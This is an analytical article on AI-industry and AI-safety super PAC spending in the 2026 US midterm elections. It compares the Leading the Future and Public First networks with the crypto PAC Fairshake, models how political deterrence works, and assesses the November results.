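Totals like those of OpenSecrets depend on which committees count as AI groups and on the date of the count. Transformer's tracker uses the same federal records but follows a curated list of PACs with known ties to the AI industry, according to its *About This Tracker* page. In late June, Rogelberg cited the tracker's total of more than $50 million, with about $22 million from "pro-innovation" groups and nearly $28 million from "pro-safety" ones. The industry was behind by that count, although it was ahead in OpenSecrets' totals.

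The two counts are close on the industry's spending and differ mostly on the safety groups' spending. The safety groups spent millions in the last days before the New York primary, so a slightly early count would miss some of it. NPR's article still contains both an early figure of $15 million for the two networks' spending on Bores and a later figure of $23 million.

Federal election records also omit most spending on state races, which interested Meta in particular, and many of the issue ads that nonprofits run. They don't cover lobbying either. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to figures from the nonprofit Issue One cited in the WYSU article. That is more than OpenSecrets' summer total for all AI super PAC spending on congressional races.

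The largest gap in disclosure comes from donors who give through nonprofits, which don't have to name them. This affects Public First more than Leading the Future, whose super PACs got almost all their money from named individuals and companies.

### Public First and Anthropic's restricted gift

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to back candidates who want to regulate AI, CNN reported. They organized it much like the rival network, Leading the Future. Public First is the lead super PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC works in Democratic contests, and Defending Our Values PAC works in Republican ones. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, supplies most of the money.

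Public First Action campaigns for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight. When Anthropic announced its gift, it said the nonprofit "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". By that description, the group could accept a federal law that preempted state laws if the law included adequate safeguards.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 on the condition that the nonprofit not use the money to "influence federal elections", according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Anthropic had given nothing more by the end of June, when the nonprofit said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Sledge links to a July 22 Reuters report about a $20 million donation, which may be a second gift.

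By September 30, Public First Action had given the three super PACs about $24.3 million, roughly four-fifths of everything they had received. If Public First Action kept to the condition, none of this came from Anthropic's restricted gift. But Anthropic is the only donor that the nonprofit's supporters or filings have made public, so voters don't know who paid for most of the ads. Transformer complained about this earlier in the year, when at least $5.5 million was untraceable.

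The condition may also restrict less than it seems to. If Anthropic's money pays for staff, research and issue campaigns, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

Anthropic's staff gave to the super PACs directly, without any such condition. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money in May, according to Transformer's *Public First*. Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, gave almost the same amount. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research, gave $600,000 across the three committees. In all, Anthropic's employees gave about $3.4 million by the end of September, much less than the $25 million the Brockmans gave Leading the Future.

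By October 22, Public First's network had spent $23.3 million in 14 races, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. More than half of this supported Bores. The next largest sums were $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee, a Democrat in North Carolina, and $1.5 million for Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican in Texas. In a Florida House race, the Republican affiliate spent $857,000 for Scott Singer and $740,000 against Daniel Franzese.

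Nearly all the network's money went to supporting candidates. It did little to punish sitting members of Congress until late in the campaign, when its Democratic affiliate spent about $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*.

### Guardrails Alliance and OpenAI's employees

Guardrails Alliance launched on June 18, five days before the New York primary, with backing from technology workers, labor unions and parents. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026) put its budget at $5 million. As with Leading the Future, that headline figure was well above the money the group actually had. It had received only $741,778 by June 30 and hoped to raise $15 million for the election cycle, according to Inc. (2026). In mid-October it disclosed another $1.65 million, bringing its total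 to about $2.4 million.

With so little money, Guardrails Alliance concentrated on opposing candidates whom Leading the Future supported. It had spent $1.2 million on this by mid-October, according to Hashim and Irwin. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that the group's autumn campaign targeted both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts. By telling voters that the AI industry had funded a candidate's ads, the group could turn the industry's help into a reason to vote against the candidate.

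According to a Transformer analysis that Inc. cites, people who listed OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who were all running for Congress. Wiener is a California state senator and a longtime advocate of AI safety laws, and Rutinel is a state representative in Colorado. Pho and Waldron (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that these donations put OpenAI's workers on the same side as their company's direct competitor.

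The sum was less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave to the other side. Sneha Revanur, who runs the pro-regulation group Encode, told Inc. that the donations matter because they come from the people who build the technology and can best see its risks. Encode benefits from that argument, but these employees had inside knowledge and were opposing their own president. Revanur also noted OpenAI's staff evidently felt free to oppose their leaders in public, which reflects better on the company.

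### Tomorrow Together, Meta and the Innovation Council

Tomorrow Together, a Democratic super PAC, launched in September. In October it announced $4 million in spending against four vulnerable House Republicans, whom it accused of siding with the AI industry (Raw Story, *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'*, 2026). It added $2.5 million in ads against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, 2026). Near the end of the month, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) described a $4 million Democratic ad campaign on AI in four swing House races. This may be the same money, since the amount and the number of races match Tomorrow Together's first announcement.

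The founders were betting that voters were angrier about AI than either party realized. Their strategy was therefore almost the opposite of Leading the Future's. They worked openly for one party and made AI central to their case against its opponents. Democratic interest in AI continued after the midterms, and in mid-November a Democratic political group began looking for ways to address voters' concerns about AI before the 2028 presidential election, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

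Other groups shared many of Leading the Future's aims but kept control of their own money. Meta created a super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state regulation of AI, according to CNN. Meta also funded groups in Texas and California, and joined Google in backing another group focused on California's legislature. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous online tracker, had found $1.9 million in spending by Meta's groups by June 22.

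The Innovation Council, led by a former deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House, planned a $100 million campaign to support the president's AI agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). The group may have competed with Leading the Future for donors. A Republican who wanted light regulation could support the Innovation Council without paying for ads that helped Democrats.

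### Whether the safety groups outspent the industry

Hashim and Irwin wrote in mid-October that Leading the Future faced a safety coalition "willing to outspend it". Two days earlier, in *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) had described "unusual power dynamics" in the surge in safety money. The table compares the super PACs in the two main networks as of September 30, the end of the last quarter before the election.

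| On September 30, 2026 | Leading the Future's network | Public First's network |
|---|---|---|
| Received from donors | $75.9 million | $29.7 million |
| Spent for all purposes | About $42 million | $27.9 million |
| Still held | About $34 million | $1.8 million |

The Public First column is the sum of its three committees' figures from Transformer's tracker, including those in *Defending Our Values PAC*, minus about $4.4 million that the lead committee passed to its affiliates. Leading the Future's cash figure comes from the latest reports available in late October, so it may reflect a few later payments.

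By this measure, the safety groups had received less than half as much as the industry's network, even including the $2.4 million that Guardrails Alliance had raised. The nonprofits may hold more, but their totals are hard to check. CNBC (2026) reported in July that the two main networks said they had raised more than $200 million. Their super PACs' filings account for only about half of that.

Spending on candidates was much closer. By July 9, Leading the Future's network had spent $24.7 million and Public First's had spent $20.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. By the middle of October, Leading the Future's network had spent $28.4 million. Public First had spent $23.3 million by October 22, Guardrails Alliance $1.2 million and Larsen's super PAC $3.3 million. With the $4 million that Tomorrow Together had announced, the safety side's total was about $32 million.

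The lead had disappeared by early December, when Leading the Future's total was $37.6 million and Public First's affiliates had spent $26.4 million. Adding Tomorrow Together's $6.5 million in announced ads and the earlier figures for the two smaller groups brings the safety side to about $37.4 million. A few million dollars could put either side ahead. The sum leaves out Meta's groups, any late spending by Guardrails Alliance, and a $3 million gift from Public First to a super PAC supporting Wiener.

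So Hashim and Irwin were right only if several independent groups count as one coalition, and then only by a small margin. But the safety groups roughly matched the industry's spending on candidates, even though their super PACs had less than half as much money. They spent almost everything they had, while Leading the Future saved a large part of its fund.

### How rival money weakens a threat

A legislator who expects help has less to fear from an attack. In the earlier example, each of 300 legislators had a 4% chance of an attack that would make her lose 20 points, an expected loss of 0.8 points. A legislator willing to lose only half a point for the rule therefore stopped supporting it. If a rival fund answers every attack and undoes half of the damage, the expected loss falls to 0.4 points, and even she keeps supporting the rule.

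But she has to believe that the help will come. If it comes only some of the time, her expected loss is

4% × 20 points × (1 − half the chance of help).

This drops to half a point when the chance of help reaches 75%. If she thinks help is less likely than that, she still gives in. A rival fund therefore needs a reputation for defending its friends, just as an industry fund needs one for attacking its critics.

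Public First began to build that reputation in New York. According to Rogelberg, Kovacevich thought its message to politicians was that it would support anyone who led a push for AI regulation. Public First backed Bores, the only candidate Leading the Future attacked, with more than $13 million. That is only one case, and the super PACs had $1.8 million left at the end of September, so they could not have repeated it unless the nonprofit gave them much more.

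Support from an AI group can also hurt a candidate, as Bores found when Think Big used his backing from Anthropic-linked groups against him. Money from either side deters or reassures politicians only if they think it wins elections. Molly White, the researcher behind Citation Needed, told NPR that whichever PAC won would use its victories as "sort of a threat" to other candidates. Neither network got a victory in New York that it could easily use this way, because Bores lost to a man who agreed with him about AI.

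Guardrails Alliance put a different kind of pressure on Leading the Future. A PAC that mostly helps friendly candidates needs them to want its help, and some may not want it if it brings attack ads about AI money. Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million by mid-October, which was too little to make candidates everywhere fear such ads, but the spending could matter to a candidate in a close race.

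### Criticism of the safety groups

Citation Needed notes that critics have suggested Anthropic is promoting policies that would benefit its own business. A company that already tests its models carefully loses less from a law requiring such tests than a less careful competitor does. It may also win customers who want a cautious supplier. According to Issue One, Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier and about 50% more than OpenAI.

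On the other hand, laws like the RAISE Act apply to large developers, including Anthropic. It would have to follow the rules it supports, and they would not mainly burden small start-ups. Either sincere worry about AI or commercial advantage could have led Anthropic to donate, and the filings can't show which mattered more.

Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's work on AI legislation, and that he doubted "any of this" would have happened without it. Anthropic's work may explain part of the industry's motive, but state legislators had their own reasons to regulate AI, and Andreessen Horowitz had already seen what a super PAC could do for crypto.

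The objections that Public First's supporters raise against Leading the Future also apply to Public First. It spent more than half of its money on a candidate who lost. Some of the rest went to candidates who probably didn't need it, such as Kevin Hern, a Republican Senate candidate in Oklahoma, who received about $808,000 in support. Victories in safe seats are no better evidence of Public First's influence than of the industry's.

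The Campaign Legal Center study criticizes both sides. It includes Anthropic in "Big AI", an "incredibly small group" of companies, executives and investors that had given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. That total may be too high, because the organization's earlier list of Leading the Future's donors contained double counting. The study's main argument, which doesn't depend on the exact sum, is that everyone else has less say when a few donors can decide which candidates are viable and which AI policies get attention, even if some of those donors want stricter rules.

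Public First's defenders could fairly argue that its money supports the majority's view, since most voters want AI regulation. That argument is stronger on the general direction of policy than on the details. The study cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life, but Public First Action campaigns mostly on safety, transparency and oversight. Its donors, most of them unknown, still choose which of the public's worries receive millions of dollars in support.

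Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure rules, better enforcement of the ban on coordinating with candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited election spending. Stronger disclosure rules alone could affect Public First, a nonprofit, more than Leading the Future, since they might reveal who gave it the $24.3 million it passed to its super PACs.

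## Why the crypto model did not carry over to AI

By October 2026 several analysts had tried to explain why Leading the Future was struggling with a method that had served Fairshake so well. Its donors had followed the crypto industry's example closely, as Campaign Legal Center notes, so most of the explanations concern differences between crypto and AI rather than mistakes in copying. Taken together, they amount to an argument that the method works only under five conditions:

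- Voters pay little attention to the issue.
- The PAC's ads can avoid the subject.
- Donors from both parties stay with the group.
- Nobody organizes or funds serious opposition.
- The public can live with what the industry wants.

The argument, which no single analyst makes in full, is that crypto met these conditions in 2024 and AI did not in 2026. But crypto did not fully meet every condition, which suggests that some matter much more than others.

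### How much voters cared

Salience is how much voters notice an issue and let it affect their vote, regardless of their opinion on it. A voter may want strict rules for cryptocurrency but never consider them when choosing a senator. The senator then gains almost nothing by supporting the rules, so even a modest threat from the industry can outweigh the benefit.

In June Piper argued that Fairshake's method worked because most voters weren't paying attention to crypto, while Americans were "beginning to care intensely" about AI and would probably care more as it spread through the economy. She called Leading the Future "a bet against AI's own importance" and noted that many of its backers were developing AI themselves. They expected AI to transform the economy, but their strategy depended on voters not seeing it as important.

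Candidates' behavior supports her, since they rarely spend campaign time on a subject they expect voters to ignore. *The year tech started losing* (Weigel, 2026) describes how the backlash against data centers had turned politicians in both parties into AI skeptics by August. One of its examples is William Lawrence, the Democratic nominee for a battleground House seat in Michigan, whose campaign against data centers set the tone for other candidates. In October, Michigan's Democratic Senate nominee, Abdul El-Sayed, called for a ban on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people.

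AI is also more familiar to voters than crypto was. In a national poll released in March, 51% of adults said they had used AI tools for "researching topics they are curious about" (Quinnipiac University, 2026). By comparison, about 7% of Americans held or used crypto in 2023. Quinnipiac also found more concern than excitement about AI, and a slight majority said the technology was developing faster than they had expected.

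The survey questions measured people's use of AI and opinions about it, not whether it would decide their vote. Someone can worry about AI and still vote on prices, immigration or party loyalty. Axios wrote in July that candidates were "not definitively winning or losing on the AI issue alone". Piper's article calling the PAC a spectacular failure appeared the day before Alex Bores lost his primary.

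Voters probably care more about some AI issues than others. A data center affects the land, water and electricity of the people who live near it. Few voters have a comparable reason to follow whether federal law should override state rules on safety reports, the question Leading the Future cared about most. AI clearly mattered more to voters than crypto did, but by October nobody had shown that it mattered enough to decide many elections.

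### When an attack also wins votes

Deterrence can fail long before an issue decides elections. The earlier example assumed that an attack only hurts the legislator. If voters care about the issue, an attack can also bring her news coverage, donations and the support of people who like the rule. Her condition for backing the rule becomes

benefit of backing it > chance of being targeted × (harm from the ads − help from the attention).

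The table uses the same numbers as before (12 attacks, 20 points of harm from the ads, and half a point that the least committed legislator would give up) and shows what happens as attention becomes more helpful.

| Help from the attention | Net effect of an attack | Expected effect with 300 backers | Expected effect with 60 backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20 points | −0.8 points | −4 points |
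| 8 points | −12 points | −0.48 points | −2.4 points |
| 20 points | None | None | None |
| 25 points | +5 points | +0.2 points | +1 point |

Even with eight points of help, a legislator who is attacked is much worse off. But the expected loss for each of the 300 backers is just under half a point, so even the least committed one keeps supporting the rule. The fund could therefore damage every candidate it attacked without deterring anyone. This result depends on enough legislators continuing to back the rule. If only 60 did, the expected loss for each would be 2.4 points, and the least committed backer would give in.

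Once the help exceeded 20 points, legislators would gain from provoking the fund. Those with the fewest allies would gain most, because the fund would be most likely to target them. An ambitious politician might then sponsor a strict bill partly in the hope of being attacked.

Bores's race is the only real test. Bot Mutiny reports that he said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and Piper's article describes him as gaining support after the attacks began. He still lost, and the net effect of the ads on his vote is unknown. In the example, though, the attention could weaken the threat against everyone else even if it helped the targeted candidate less than the ads hurt him.

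An attack on one politician can also help her colleagues. After the June primaries, Axios wrote that the industry's groups had made AI "a more visible issue for voters" while trying to influence the debate. If, for example, coverage of the New York race made supporting AI rules worth 0.4 points more to a legislator in another state who had been willing to give up 0.5 points, she would now give up 0.9, more than the original expected loss of 0.8. Fairshake did not have this problem in 2024, because voters learned nothing about crypto from its ads against Katie Porter.

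### Ads that left out the subject

Weigel notes that the crypto industry's ads don't try to sell voters on crypto, and that gambling and prediction-market companies don't praise gambling in theirs. Their pollsters find that people are uneasy about gambling and don't expect to get rich from digital coins, so the companies run ads about whatever voters already care about. Leading the Future's affiliates likewise avoided AI by running ads about Trump and immigration enforcement, but the PAC could not control whether reporters and opponents told voters who had paid for them.

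Few Americans had heard of either super PAC in the spring of 2026. In a Politico poll, 9% of respondents had heard of Leading the Future and 3% had heard of Fairshake. Leading the Future was better known even though it was less than a year old and had spent far less. The polling firm Public First, which is not the AI network of the same name, surveyed 2,035 American adults online from April 11 to 14, according to the crypto exchange MEXC. It weighted the answers by age, race, gender, location and education, and the margin of error was 2.2 points.

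According to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), a repost of Politico's article, 41% of the poll's respondents said special interest groups had too much influence on American politics, 23% said the right amount and 12% said too little. The 41% might resent an AI super PAC if they learned about it, although the question covered special interests of every kind. Politico thought skepticism of the AI and crypto industries could become a backlash if Americans grew tired of the spending, which implies that this had not yet happened.

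Data for Progress later surveyed likely voters in three Midwestern states, Ohio, Michigan and Iowa. About three-quarters of the more than 3,000 respondents said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped her. Guardrails Alliance, which was attacking candidates for receiving such help, paid for the poll. The result probably overstates the effect, because respondents were reacting to a single fact, while actual voters also weigh the candidate's party and everything else they know about her.

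The two polls are consistent. Most voters disliked the idea of AI money in campaigns, but few could have named the largest group spending it, so the PAC's opponents had to pay to tell voters about it. They succeeded in New York, where the race attracted national coverage. In most other places, avoiding the subject seems to have kept working for the PAC, at least through the primaries, when nearly all the candidates it supported won. The argument that the AI industry could not copy crypto's approach is weakest on this point.

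### Hidden sponsors online

The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, could not avoid talking about AI as easily, because its job was to change opinions about it. Some of its critics' most serious allegations concern attempts to change those opinions without telling audiences who was paying.

*The Influence Machine*, a Substack article, describes one such campaign, which the journalist Taylor Lorenz investigated for WIRED. In April 2026, a marketing agency called SM4 offered lifestyle influencers on TikTok and Instagram $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI. Build American AI supplied the brief. It included sample scripts in which the influencers would accuse China of taking jobs from Americans, and the last words of one script were "I'm Team USA!!!" Viewers would have seen what looked like a personal opinion. The agency wanted creators with left-leaning followers, but a Republican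 operative replied when Lorenz asked Build American AI for comment.

The website of Bleeding the Future, a campaign against the PAC, lists two more allegations. One is that an X account called "Jonathan Doomer" posed as an AI critic and called for political violence to discredit real activists. The other is that the PAC funded Acutus, a news site where AI systems allegedly pose as human journalists and publish pro-industry articles.

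The evidence for these claims is uneven. The "Jonathan Doomer" account was probably among the anonymous accounts that Build American AI traced to an outside vendor, because the Midas Project had exposed it shortly before, in early June. That admission links the posts to the nonprofit's vendor but does not show that the nonprofit's leaders ordered them. The Acutus allegation comes from an investigation by the site Model Republic, which claimed in its headline only that the PAC "appears to be using" Acutus.

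The PAC says its tactics are legal, and it may well be right, but most of the criticism is about deception rather than lawbreaking. The tactics were also a problem for the PAC because its election ads worked best when nobody thought about AI, and each time a tactic was exposed, journalists had a new story about the industry's money.

### Donors under pressure from both parties

Ron Conway's regret fits Hashim and Irwin's complaint about partisan moves, but donors also faced pressure from Republicans. According to NBC News' *'Slap in the face'*, White House officials were annoyed that the group planned to support AI-friendly candidates in both parties, which could help Democrats win back Congress. They also objected to Josh Vlasto because he had worked for Schumer.

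One official told NBC that donors should "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world" and that the White House was monitoring who was involved. AI companies had good reason to take the warning seriously because they were relying on the administration to help override state laws. A donor who gave to both parties could therefore offend both the president and the Democrats.

It is hard to say how many donors the White House's warning scared off. No potential donor has publicly said they stayed away because of it. Marc Andreessen, a close adviser to Trump, and his partner later funded the PAC's second large payment.

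By the end of October, Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) had reported that Leading the Future, once billed as a "death star" for AI's critics, appeared to be "flickering out". It was losing donors and spending far less than the other leading tech industry PACs, according to the article. An unnamed Democratic bundler (someone who collects campaign donations from many people) from Silicon Valley said, "They're trying to hide right now." The article has no byline, and a Democratic fundraiser is better placed to know what donors were saying than what the PAC was planning.

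Leading the Future's quarrels with people in both parties are a less convincing explanation than they first appear, because Fairshake had also offended both sides and its fund kept growing. Leading the Future could probably have survived these quarrels if the largest AI companies had agreed about regulation, as crypto's main donors did.

### Organized opponents

In an October 16 analysis for his and Irwin's newsletter, Shakeel Hashim wrote that Brockman and Chris Lehane had underestimated how angry their own staff would be and how much money supporters of AI safety would spend against them, some of it from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Crypto's critics had no comparable fund in 2024, so a legislator Fairshake attacked could not expect anyone to match its spending.

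Bleeding the Future tried to weaken the PAC through more conventional political organizing. The people behind QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, assembled more than 50 groups, including the Sunrise Movement, Indivisible and End Citizens United. The organizers wrote that they had no higher priority than making the PAC "toxic". They asked politicians to pledge to reject Leading the Future. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York signed, along with several candidates. The organizers also published a tracker of members of Congress titled "Did ChatGPT Buy Your Rep?"

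A super PAC buys ads itself and gives no money to candidates, so a candidate has nothing to refuse and can only denounce the ads. The pledge works through reputation, because an industry's helpful ads are worth less to a politician if activists will use them to accuse her of having been bought.

But most signers gave up little. Markey has sponsored an AI civil rights bill and was unlikely to get the PAC's support anyway. The PAC still endorsed other Democrats, Representatives Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, in May, according to Axios. The campaign also oversimplified when it called the PAC a creation of "ChatGPT & Palantir", since the PAC's known links to both companies were through individual backers.

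Public concern about AI produced some of this opposition, since activists can recruit 50 organizations more easily when many people already worry about an issue. But the larger sums came from a few wealthy people who knew the technology well and had strong views about its dangers. They might have fought Leading the Future even if ordinary voters had cared as little about AI as they did about crypto.

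### An unpopular position

Hashim thought the PAC's biggest mistake was supporting the override of state AI laws without an equivalent federal standard. He considered that position "untenable" after several months of incidents in which AI systems went out of control, and he thought these incidents were foreseeable. He wrote that voters overwhelmingly wanted AI regulation and that "no amount of PAC money can overcome that."

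Hashim had criticized the PAC since its launch, when he described its aim as throwing "obscene amounts of money at politicians". His publication's coverage reportedly helped fuel the backlash at OpenAI, so he was analyzing a decline that the coverage may have helped cause. He had no reason to look for signs that the PAC was succeeding, though his diagnosis could still be right.

Rick Claypool, a research director at Public Citizen, reached a similar conclusion in an interview with Sledge. He said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout", as well as AI systems that people had not asked for and could not escape, and that might take their jobs or even kill them. Public Citizen had been warning about such groups since 2024, so he had an interest in this explanation, but the Gallup poll on data centers supports what he said about the buildout.

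Leading the Future would dispute that it opposes regulation. Vlasto told CNBC that Congress needed to find the right rules "now and urgently", because the technology was still young but people were adopting it quickly. The three Democrats the PAC endorsed in May had all said that AI needs regulation, citing reasons that included privacy, security, jobs and the environment. On this account, the PAC agrees with the public that AI should be regulated, and its dispute with its opponents is over which level of government should do it.

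That defense has some merit, because a voter who tells a pollster she wants AI regulation hasn't chosen between state and federal rules. Even Brad Carson, who runs the rival Public First network, told CNBC that "everybody from the right to the left" recognizes that the government has to take an interest in powerful new models. If nearly everyone supports regulation in general, a politician can satisfy voters by promising it and still support the weak version the industry prefers. The PAC's reluctance to name the obligations it would accept makes this interpretation more plausible, but it also gives voters little reason to believe the PAC shares their position.

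Unpopular policies alone don't explain why Leading the Future did worse than Fairshake, because crypto was not popular either. Politico found Americans uneasy about both industries, and Weigel's account suggests that crypto companies avoid mentioning their product for that reason. Fairshake did well because few people based their vote on crypto, and an unpopular policy does a politician little harm if voters don't notice it. Piper's explanation is therefore more basic than Hashim's, since Leading the Future's position became a liability mainly because people had started to pay attention to AI.

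### Influence that leaves no trace

These explanations all assume that Leading the Future was failing, and by October leaders of its own industry were saying so. Early that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Charles (2026) soon reported the comment under the headline *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*. On October 24, Landymore (2026) argued in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* that the donors were not getting the political capital they had hoped for. Altman's admission is striking because he heads Brockman's company, but OpenAI had spent months distancing itself from the PAC, and dismissing political spending altogether helped it do that.

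However, filings do not record deterrence, such as when a legislator drops her own bill after reading about the $8.2 million spent against Bores. Common Dreams' *'F\*ck the Consultants'* (2026) quoted a complaint in September that candidates were avoiding AI "for fear of unleashing attack ads" from super PACs, even though regulation was popular with voters in both parties. If that was true, Leading the Future was getting what it wanted even in races where it had spent nothing.

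Hashim accepted this kind of reasoning for crypto. Writing in Transformer in August 2025, he said that Fairshake had "likely convinced many other politicians to go easy on crypto" to avoid its anger. A year later he judged Leading the Future mainly by its donors, its spending and the races it had entered. Analysts should apply the same standard to both groups, either by looking for hidden effects in AI as well or by being less confident that Fairshake had them.

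A candidate's silence on AI is hard to interpret, though. She might fear an attack, her consultants might think voters care more about the cost of living, or she might not have decided what she thinks. The complaint in Common Dreams also came from people who wanted Democrats to campaign against the AI industry, and blaming super PACs gave them a flattering explanation for why more candidates had not joined them.

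Comparing politicians who have much to fear from an attack with those who have little could help separate these motives. If fear of the PAC was the main reason for silence, candidates in safe seats should have been much more willing to talk about AI than candidates in close races. The few known cases don't fit that pattern well. Lawrence was running in a battleground district when he campaigned against data centers, and El-Sayed called for his ban on superintelligence three weeks before a statewide election. But both may be unusually bold, and others may still have kept quiet.

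The lack of new federal law is also weak evidence of the PAC's power. CNBC reported in July that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI legislation in 2026 because few working days remained. That shortage would also have stopped the national framework that Leading the Future wanted.

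## What the November 2026 results showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, and the crypto and AI industries' super PACs lost most of the competitive races they had spent money on. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses in the 12 such races decided by the next morning, with $74.7 million spent on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. Yet Fairshake soon claimed a success rate of about 92%.

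The two counts differ because an industry super PAC can count its wins in all races or only in competitive ones. Its donors care more about how politicians behave in office and which laws they pass, but those results are harder to trace to the money. Campaign Legal Center says super PAC spending also affects who can run for office, and a count of wins leaves out people who decided not to run.

### Why Fairshake's 92% misleads

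*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter the network had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races, or 92%. Fairshake had claimed 91% in 2024, the year it made its reputation. By this measure, 2026 was slightly better, even though the industry had just lost the most expensive race it had ever entered.

The *Election results* page of White's tracker counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it "Toss-up" or "Lean" beforehand, and treats one party as the favorite if they rated it "Likely" or "Solid". The table applies this distinction to Fairshake. White gives the totals for favorites, for all 18 competitive races and for the four competitive general election races. The primary figures are the totals for all competitive races minus those for the general election races.

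| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Won | Entered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was the favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive primaries and runoffs | 9 | 14 | 64% |
| Competitive general election races | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| All races | 84 | 92 | 91% |

White counts two fewer wins and one fewer race than Fairshake does, but the overall win rates are nearly the same. Fairshake could have lost all 18 competitive races and still reported an 80% win rate.

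Fairshake spread its money unevenly across the races, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent supported the losing side. The largest loss was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown ran in a special election for the Senate seat JD Vance had vacated. Crypto groups spent $64 million supporting the Republican, Jon Husted, and opposing Brown, who won. Some of this probably came from groups outside Fairshake, because White puts Fairshake's spending on its three competitive general election losses, including Ohio, at $58.6 million.

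When Brown lost his Senate race in 2024, Fairshake took credit, declaring that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." Two years later the industry spent about 60% more against him in Ohio, and he won. The ads may have cost him a similar number of votes each time. But 2024 was a good year for Republicans in Ohio, so Brown was already likely to lose, and 2026 was a terrible year for them nationally. The swing between the parties probably mattered more than the money in both races.

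The industry also lost an ally in Wisconsin, where Bryan Steil, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat despite $1.9 million in crypto spending. Fairshake's only win in a competitive general election race was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent who had spoken well of crypto. Osborn's opponent, Pete Ricketts, sat on the Senate Banking Committee.

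Other members of Congress may learn as much from Shomari Figures's race as from Brown's. Crypto money helped elect Figures, an Alabama Democrat, in 2024. In 2026 the industry dropped him and spent more than $200,000 opposing him and supporting his Republican opponent, but he won, even though his district had been redrawn to favor Republicans. His victory shows that a member can lose the industry's support and stay in Congress, but not that one could survive a full attack, because the sum was small by Fairshake's standards.

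White concludes that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear Fairshake. That is plausible, but Fairshake won most of its competitive primaries. A lawmaker in a safe seat who worries mainly about a primary challenge could still avoid provoking Fairshake.

### Leading the Future's losses in close races

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to Stan. Their largest expenditure in a competitive general election race was the $4.8 million that two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat.

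Other sources give lower figures for the race. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups in AI politics, reports $3.2 million based on federal records. White counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money across Graham's primary runoff and the general election. The figures probably differ because the sources counted at different times and did not all include the runoff.

South Carolina was one of the few races where the PAC could not keep AI from becoming a campaign issue. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". The nickname was easy to justify because Graham's backers included Building the Future, the super PAC launched alongside a campaign to defend data centers. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes several victory speeches, including one in which Andrews promised that local people would make decisions about their communities,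 "not the billionaires or data center companies". Brown told his supporters in Ohio, "I do not work for data centers."

Gage counts Aaron Flint's loss in Montana's 1st district and Laurie Buckhout's in North Carolina's 1st as two more defeats for Leading the Future in competitive seats. The network had spent about $590,000 on Flint, according to Stan, and $509,000 on Buckhout, according to White. But it supported Buckhout in her primary, which she won. It may also have spent the Flint money on his primary, because as of late October Graham was the only candidate the network had supported in a competitive general election race.

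This is why Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, calls South Carolina the only competitive race that Leading the Future entered. The PAC's record is therefore zero wins in either one race or three, depending on whether a November loss counts as a defeat for a PAC that helped the candidate win the nomination. Either way, there were too few races to show much about how well its ads worked.

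Most of the other money went to candidates who were very likely to win. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites. For example, the PAC endorsed Representative Ritchie Torres of New York in May. Crypto and AI super PACs spent $2.8 million supporting him, all but $5,000 of it in his primary, and he was re-elected.

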